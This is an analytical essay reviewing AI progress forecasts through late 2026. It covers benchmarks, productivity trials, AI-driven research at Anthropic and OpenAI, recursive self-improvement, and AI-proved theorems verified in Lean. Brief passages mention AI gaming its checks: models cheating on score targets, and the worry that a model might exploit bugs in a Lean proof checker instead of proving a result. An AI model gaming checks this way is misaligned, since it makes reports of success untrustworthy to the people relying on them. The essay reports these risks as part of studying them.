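GPT-4.5 disappointed many users in early 2025, mostly because models trained to reason had already overtaken it. It is the usual example for a milder version of the argument, which accepts that loss keeps falling but holds that useful abilities no longer improve as expected. GPT-4.5 scored about 20 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and 26 points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Scores on these tests usually rise by 14 and 19 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so both gains are what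 about 25 times as much compute would normally bring. On the ECI, GPT-4.5 was two points above the trend for models without reasoning but five points behind o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier.

Ege Erdil's argument about inference costs implies that developers should usually increase both the compute they use for training and the compute they use for longer reasoning. Some people conclude instead that developers should spend their compute on longer reasoning rather than on training.

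The formula for loss implies diminishing returns, since each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the compute. This had not stopped progress by late 2026, when the ECI was still close to its trend. However, the index does not measure how much of that progress came from larger training runs, so gains from reinforcement learning could be masking a slowdown in pretraining.

### What benchmarks leave out

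Much real work has neither clear instructions nor a scoring rule. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on average, short of the standard for a colleague's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported a later test of six models, including newer versions of those two. None met the standard, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

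METR's new tasks showed similar weaknesses. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These weaknesses matter a great deal for forecasts of AI's use in research, because choosing a good question is a large part of research. Models may still be improving at such tasks, but both organisations have only just begun to measure them, so there is no trend to extrapolate yet.

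Test questions can also leak into training data, and developers can train for a particular test. Suppose a model would get half the questions right without any leaks, but a fifth of the questions have leaked and it gets all of those right. It will score 60%. In the worked example above, this would put the model about three months ahead of its true position. If every model benefits equally, the dates shift but the slope stays about the same. Epoch AI similarly argues that developers trained for earlier benchmarks too, and models still became more useful. This argument is weaker if developers train for tests more than they used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes growing doubts about the reliability of benchmarks. Epoch AI reached a verdict on four benchmarks in October and judged three of them flawed.

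The choice of tests introduces another bias. Epoch AI's forecasts leave out tasks on which models have not begun to improve, so a reader who treated the included tasks as representative of all intellectual work would expect far too much. Leaving out these tasks can also make the forecasts too cautious. In 2025, Epoch AI gave proving a substantial new theorem unaided as an example of a task without measurable progress, but within about a year models were producing important proofs. Models may learn to do an omitted task within months or not for decades, and we cannot tell which from the curves.

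### Forecasts of general AI

This is the main reason Epoch AI gives no date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person. AGI arrives only when models can do even the hardest of those tasks, and an average such as the ECI can keep rising while one essential ability does not improve. Nobody knows how much compute the missing abilities would take, or whether they need a new method. Attempts to calculate the amount from biology, such as Biological Anchors, have given very different answers.

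People who give dates for general AI rely on judgement and often define the term differently. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires only that a model match most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and considers Claude Fable 5.2 almost there. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he expected one within two to three years. He has proposed a test in which a system is trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could work out general relativity.

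Shane Legg, another founder of the company, uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", which is roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks ordinary people can. In November, Legg gave it a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, Digg reported.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives much later dates. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests.

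Hassabis and Legg can see models that outsiders cannot, but they also lead a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress. The panel has less of a stake, but it answered in April and May, before the mathematical results of the autumn, and some members might now choose earlier dates. Much of the gap between Legg's forecast and the panel's comes from their different milestones, since an AI could do everything an ordinary person can do at a desk by 2027 and still be worse than the best tax lawyers in 2040.

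## Software engineering and automated AI research

Epoch AI expected models to solve SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, in 2026 and the harder RE-Bench in 2027. By 2030, it expected them to write complex scientific software from a plain description. Models learn programming unusually well because a computer can run their code and check the result within seconds. AI developers build new models largely by programming, so AI that programs better could speed up everything else in the forecast.

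### The benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects. For each one, a model gets the project's code and a description of a bug or a missing feature, and has to change the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. Almost all the tasks involve only one or two files.

The best score was about 70% when Epoch AI made its forecast, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 80% in November 2025. There may have been little room left to improve, because at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are faulty. If those tasks reject correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a model could score higher only if it had seen the answers. So Epoch AI's date was about right, but nobody can confirm it with a score near 100%.

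RE-Bench resembles the take-home tests for research engineering jobs. Each task takes a person about eight hours. In one, the model must make a slow program run as fast as possible. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. Epoch AI counted 1.5 as solved, because the highest possible score is uncertain. Models can now finish some tasks that take a person a week, so 2027 looks like a cautious date for reaching that score. Anthropic gives each new model a similar test, in which it has to speed up training code. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

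Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, has much larger tasks. A model has to recreate an entire program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include data tools, cryptography and software for analysing genes. The model's version must produce exactly the same output as the original, even on tests that the model never sees. Epoch AI's main ranking uses the 15 medium and large programs, and models have to recreate each one in two programming languages.

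When the software benchmark MirrorCode came out in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, and every model failed the hardest tasks. Stronger models have been released since. One model worked on a single task for 19 days at a cost of $2,600, according to The Decoder. That is about $137 a day, much less than a programmer earns in a rich country. Earlier software benchmarks often capped spending at $1 to $10 per task.

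All these benchmarks give the model a clear target. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark that thoroughly tested open-ended jobs, such as developing a new database from a few general requirements.

### Trials with working programmers

Epoch AI forecasts that by 2030 AI assistants will raise researchers' productivity by at least 10% to 20% in work that needs no experiments. It bases this minimum on trials with programmers, mainly three field experiments that Kevin Cui and colleagues published in 2025. The experiments included 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each company gave a randomly chosen group access to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests the next lines of code.

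Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, or took about 21% less time per task. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers used Copilot more and gained more from it. Cui and colleagues mainly counted pull requests, batches of changes that a developer submits for approval. This count could also rise if developers split the same work into smaller batches.

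In METR's trial, by contrast, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers who did 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

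Both results can be right. A newcomer gains from an assistant that knows common programming patterns, while someone with five years on a project may spend more time correcting suggestions than writing the code. METR's trial was also small. Six of the seven studies that Becker and colleagues reviewed found gains of 20% to 70%, though Epoch AI considers the negative one, METR's, perhaps the most thorough.

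METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but could not get a reliable result. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026), which probably made the measured benefit too small. Suppose AI would halve the time for four of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and not affect the other six, a true saving of 20%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the experiment to be sure of having AI for them, the measured saving on the remaining seven is only 7%.

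Some people misread the new data as proof of an 18% gain, as *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) points out. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall, and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit. But this reanalysis cannot include the tasks that developers withheld.

These trials support the 10% to 20% floor only loosely, because they tested tools from 2022 to 2025. Programmers now give whole tasks to agents and often run several at once, which also makes it hard to say how long any one task took. For scientists, much depends on how much of their work AI speeds up. If a scientist spends a share p of working time on programming, and AI makes the programming m times as fast, total output grows by this factor:

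1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ m)

A scientist who spends 30% of the week programming would get 18% more done if AI doubled programming speed, and only 43% more even if programming took no time. Scientists who program a lot therefore seem likely to reach the floor for productivity gains, but others will reach it only if AI also helps with reading, analysis and writing.

### Why automatic checks matter

By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games. Games are published as machine code generated from the source code, and recovering readable source code used to take teams of volunteers years. According to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced on 15 October that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work.

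The task suits AI because the original game provides a nearly perfect check, as TechSpot noted in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026). An agent writes possible source code for one small piece of the game, compiles it and compares the result with the game's machine code. If 12 of 200 instructions differ, the agent can see which ones, change the source and try again. It can do this thousands of times without human review. A perfect match is hard to fake, and a wrong attempt uses only a little computing time.

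Scientific software often has no such original to check against. Suppose a model writes a program to predict how far a pollutant will have spread through groundwater by 2040. One wrong sign in a rarely used part of the code might change the answer by 5%, but the program would still run and its maps would look reasonable. Nobody could compare them with the right answer, because the program was written to find it.

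Scientists can partly check the program by running it on a simple case they can solve by hand, or by confirming that the total amount of pollutant stays the same when none enters or leaves. They can also ask a second model to write the program independently and compare the results. If each model makes a serious error in 10% of its programs, and the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But two models trained on the same textbooks may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the results are right.

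Scientific programming benchmarks only include problems with known answers, because their makers need those answers to score the models. A model could therefore meet Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 and still produce software that takes a scientist days to check. Scientists could soon have far more software than they do now in fields with good ways to check it, but in other fields checking could become the bottleneck.

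### AI research inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI now use their own models to do much of the work of building the next ones. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code as they had from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because writing more code does not always mean writing better code. On the hardest and least clearly specified programming tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

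IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes an attempt by Anthropic to also measure how much of its research AI does. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it was automated. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

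In October 2025 Sam Altman set public targets for OpenAI to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had met the first target. By "intern" the company meant a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had already told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

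By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that its research staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full day to the total. The typical researcher used over $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

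People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Staff found the agents very good at fixing problems with OpenAI's internal systems. Fewer researchers came to several teams' help sessions in 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. But planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents did. This matches what several AI researchers predicted to Epoch AI in 2024, that models would take over programming before they could compete at choosing research ideas.

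More code and more experiments do not necessarily mean faster progress. The best evidence on whether progress has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including results from unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

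These estimates are very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own index has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

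METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help explained about 80% of it. If that guess is right, Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times its earlier rate without that help. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

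The result surprised even people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

### When the loop speeds itself up

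If better AI does more research, and that research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each further doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it. The time it takes therefore changes by this factor:

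2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is above 1, the factor is below 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer. Ten doublings make AI about 1,000 times as efficient. If the first takes two months, all ten take the following time:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 49 months |
| 1 | The same | 20 months |
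| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 13 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 7 months |

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records of how much testing went into each improvement.

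A rough calculation shows why the estimates vary so much. If efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or 1.6. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress alone widens this to a range of about 0.9 to 2.4. But if research effort mostly means computing power for experiments, which might quadruple each year, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 4, or 0.8. The same historical data can therefore imply either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on whether researchers or computing power drove progress.

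Even a high r would not allow endless acceleration, because every task needs some minimum amount of computing and r should fall as methods approach that minimum. Nobody knows how far current methods are from it.

### Whether experiments would hold it back

The strongest reason to doubt a rapid loop is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A thousand AI researchers who share one cluster may spend most of their time waiting for results. Experiments took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and the company now says compute may become a more important limit as others disappear.

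Suppose researchers and experiment compute matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the researchers increases effort by only about 40%. The loop would then accelerate only if r exceeded 2, instead of 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take 26% longer than the last. AI would still speed up research, but the acceleration would not sustain itself.

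Better methods can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a test model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many such tests. Automated researchers could also catch errors before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early and choose more informative experiments. But many methods show their full value only at large scale, as the Transformer did. If each new idea must be tested at close to the size of the largest models, and those models keep growing, reducing the compute needed for small experiments will not help enough.

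Past data do not settle whether plentiful automated researchers could make up for scarce chips. In a 2025 study of four AI companies, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily researchers could replace compute. Their simplest model gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, high enough for extra researchers to make up for the shortage. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with frontier models, the elasticity fell to about zero, which means extra researchers would hardly help without more compute.

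METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, which is some evidence against the objection, though the details are redacted. The finding also covers only one year, when the company's compute was growing quickly. If compute growth slows around the end of the decade, experiments may limit progress more just as AI researchers become most plentiful.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses it to estimate how much researchers' work has sped up. Progress comes partly from more training compute, whose growth did not speed up, so for overall progress to double in speed, better methods must have arrived perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If experiments and researchers matter equally, the researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks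 the current figure may be about ten, because the easiest ideas are found first.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, close to Cotra's estimate. Such reports are weak evidence, because the developers in METR's first trial did not notice that AI was slowing them down. In May, METR (2026) similarly criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Cotra's figure also depends on how much compute is assumed to matter. If methods arrive 2.5 times as fast and researchers account for 80% of progress instead of half, their work only needs to have sped up about threefold.

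### Patel's forecast and Erdil's

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, would take most of a decade or longer to arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he explains why he changed his mind in November. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. By 2030 he expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field.

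Mathematics persuaded Patel more than anything else. Within about three years, models went from failing at simple addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem. They did this mostly through persistence and by combining ideas from different fields, without inventing new theories. Patel thinks the lack of new theories matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because a mathematician wants to understand why a theorem is true, while an AI company is happy with any change that improves its models. He adds that the Transformer, published in 2017, combined existing ideas, and that somebody could have invented it two years earlier.

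Critics object that AI research has no automatic check for what matters most. A model that tries to maximise a score may find a way to cheat, and choosing a good score is much of the work. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that developers already have several good measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. A method that improves all of these is probably a real advance. He also argues that AI could take over work on training data, because a study he funded found that most gains came from better filtering and better synthetic data, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

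This reply works better for the early stages of training than for the later ones, which train abilities that are harder to score, such as noticing a flawed research plan. Patel answers that general improvements carry over. For example, reasoning methods that developers first used for school mathematics now help in many other fields.

Ege Erdil, whose argument about inference costs supports part of Epoch AI's forecast, expects slower change. On Patel's podcast, he gave a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance of such an explosion above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027.

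Erdil had argued in 2025 that compute for experiments would limit automated research. He also thought models still lacked several important abilities. Earlier abilities, such as fluent language and reasoning, had arrived only with enormous increases in compute, which companies cannot sustain for long. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. On this view, very clever AI is one of many things that have to improve together.

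The comparison with the Industrial Revolution applies better to the economy than to AI research, because a company can improve its models without waiting for new laws or infrastructure. The argument that AI still lacks necessary abilities applies to both. That argument has become somewhat weaker since 2025, because models have learned to do difficult mathematics sooner than most people expected, but they still struggle with open-ended work.

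Patel expects automated research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, about six years' worth, into a single year. If he is right, Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 is far too low. AI could do practically all desk research by then, including choosing the questions, and laboratories and clinical trials would be the main limits on science.

If Erdil's median is right, AI will still write most software in 2030 and carry out long, well-defined research tasks. People will choose the problems and judge results that no program can check. This is close to what Epoch AI described, though programming has reached that point sooner. But Erdil also gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, so there is a substantial risk that this forecast is much too low.

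Progress could also stay at about twice its old rate. The four years from late 2026 would then bring about eight years of progress at the old rate, so the models of late 2030 would be about as capable as the old trend implies for late 2034.

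## Mathematics and theoretical computer science

In September 2025, Epoch AI thought models might solve FrontierMath, one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks, as early as 2027. Mathematicians expected such a model to be a useful assistant that could check calculations, find relevant results and turn proof sketches into formal proofs. Epoch AI considered it only "plausible" that AI would prove substantial theorems on its own before 2030. By December 2026, AI had proved hundreds of new theorems and had proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance.

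Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman were bolder in their 2025 conversation for Epoch AI. Sevilla thought AI would probably do most of the work on one famous problem by 2030, such as the Riemann hypothesis, though "maybe not that specific one". Edelman replied that it would not be very surprising to see AI solve the Riemann hypothesis within five years, and AI did so in a little over one.

### FrontierMath

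FrontierMath consists of original problems with answers that a program can check, usually numbers or short formulas. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, are research-level. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

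A numerical answer does not show how the model found it. To find how many patterns of size 1,000 follow some rule, for example, a model can count those of sizes 1 to 6, guess a formula and get the right number without proving anything. Epoch AI therefore worried in 2025 that the benchmark overstated how well models could reason. A proof is a stricter test because the model has to justify every step.

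### What AI proved in 2026

According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, AI first solved a fairly well-known problem in May, when an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In October, OpenAI published 706 significant results at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop".

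Later that month, OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture in all dimensions. People had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. For instance, a circular ripple travelling inwards makes a tall peak at the centre that disappears a moment later. At a random moment, waves are usually much less focused than in the worst case.

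The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one in every direction, like the area a needle covers as it turns. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture says it must still have full dimension, which is three in ordinary space, compared with two for a sheet. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case in 2025.

*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the key to the AI's proof was a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a computer-checked version the next day. Its staff then asked outside experts how to release it, and the experts advised publishing the AI's own text.

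The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. It says that, apart from the negative even numbers, every zero is a complex number with real part 1/2. This limits how irregular the primes can be. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula, the logarithmic integral, gives a number only 38,263 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for primes up to x is always less than

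√x × ln x ÷ 8π

for all but small x. That is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. They started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for an easier version of the problem. The argument relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated ones. If each of N points is a zero repeated at least m times, then N is at most d ÷ m, so more repetition gives a tighter limit. For the ordinary whole numbers, mathematicians lacked a good equivalent of a repeated zero.

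Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then proposed a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which does the job of one more repetition. For primes up to X, the chain has √X theta lifts. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end, and that he has little mastery of some of the theory it used.

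The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Alpöge also produced an English version of more than 250,000 pages, but considered it unreadable and did not publish it.

OpenAI improved on two of the best-known algorithms in computer science, one for the Fourier transform and one for multiplication. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a second of sound, into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n measurements, and the best method for multiplying two n-digit numbers took about as many. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes AI-generated algorithms from 6 October that need very slightly fewer steps for both tasks. Most experts had believed that n log n was the best possible for multiplication.

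On 24 November, OpenAI found the exact rate at which the number of operations needed to compute a Fourier transform grows with the number of measurements, n. The result applies to the standard linear-circuit model, which allows only simple arithmetic operations. Andreas Maier reported in December that about n√(log n) operations are enough, that no method in this model can use substantially fewer, and that a computer had checked the proof. For a million measurements, n√(log n) is about 4.5 million, compared with about 20 million for n log n, the growth rate of the standard fast Fourier transform. The actual saving could be much smaller or zero, because both formulas leave out constant factors.

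On 2 December, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. In some number systems, a number can break down into basic factors in more than one way. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Class groups measure how badly unique factorisation fails, and the conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them, and a computer checked the main theorems.

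### How a computer checks a proof

Most of these proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from earlier results. Mathematicians keep a shared library, Mathlib. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that each result they add makes later proofs easier.

Until recently, translating a proof into Lean was slow. In 2020, Johan Commelin thought that formalising one difficult proof by Peter Scholze could take a year or more, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). AI can now formalise the proofs in ordinary papers. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. This part of Epoch AI's forecast therefore came true four years early.

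Lean can check a proof, but not whether the statement being proved is the one people care about. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If someone writes this in Lean for all natural numbers, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

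Long definitions make such mistakes much harder to see. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

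The Riemann proof avoids this problem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described the one-line formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Experts had examined that line before there was a proof, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that line.

The checking program could also have a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people feared that a model might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one try this without being asked. He created a checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result, assuming ordinary set theory is sound.

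Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran several checkers on the Riemann proof, and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one of them, con-leche, accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Claude wrote con-leche, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), so a Claude model helped to check Claude's own work. But checkers that other people wrote in different programming languages also accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof one day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

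### Why checking helps AI so much

A person reading ten pages of Alpöge's unpublished text every working day would need about 100 years to finish it, while a computer needs minutes. This speed lets developers use reinforcement learning on proofs without paying an expert to mark each attempt. Lean also almost never rewards a wrong proof, whereas a numerical test such as FrontierMath can reward a lucky guess. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from Lean this way before general-purpose models were good at proofs.

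The checker is just as useful while a model is writing a proof. If one line in a million were wrong, a proof of 17 million lines would contain about 17 errors, and a single error can invalidate a proof. Lean rejects a faulty line immediately, so the model can try another. The model can therefore produce far longer correct proofs than it could in one attempt.

Errors still get through when proofs are not checked in Lean. OpenAI has retracted three papers from its October release because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Mathematicians have adjusted to this risk. During the September rivalry over Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University held back one of his joint results with Alpöge because Lean had not finished verifying it (Computational Complexity, 2026).

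### What AI has not done

Four Millennium problems were still at least partly open in late November 2026: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and half of the Yang–Mills problem. OpenAI had published partial results on Hodge and on Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer. It had also published a proof of the other half of Yang–Mills, which physicists were reviewing.

Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes a search where AI did less well. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is roughly the number of independent fractional solutions needed to build all the others. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 and did not settle whether ranks have a limit. A new record curve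 is easy to check but does little to answer that question, which probably needs a new idea.

People also posed the questions behind all the major results described here. Models can easily produce true statements that nobody has written down before, such as "the sum of the first 73 primes is even", but almost all of them are worthless. The Riemann hypothesis was a good question because hundreds of papers followed from it, but this took more than a century to become clear. AI may already be able to suggest good conjectures, but mathematicians will need years to find out which ones are fruitful.

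### How mathematicians have responded

Mathematicians normally learn from a proof why a theorem is true. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because proving it should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Alpöge's account suggests that the proof contains such a connection, but nobody has read the whole argument. Alpöge expects much shorter versions soon. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) already describes a simpler proof of another result, a theorem in computer science that OpenAI and Anthropic had proved just a month before.

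In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. This is a sensible way to share the work, but it also means that academics spend their time explaining results that a company chose. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but warn that rushing to put all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage. If an early definition is wrong, for instance, everything people build on it will be about the wrong object.

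Credit has become harder to assign. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution within hours of Buckmaster's post about his and Alpöge's progress, and was criticized for how it had treated them. Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger result in November. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a different proof without AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Masullo says his 940-page draft still has many problems. Even if he fixes them all, he will get much less recognition than he would have a month earlier.

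The Clay prize for the Riemann hypothesis is also undecided. A 250,000-page text that nobody can read is hard to publish, and the prize rules require formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance.

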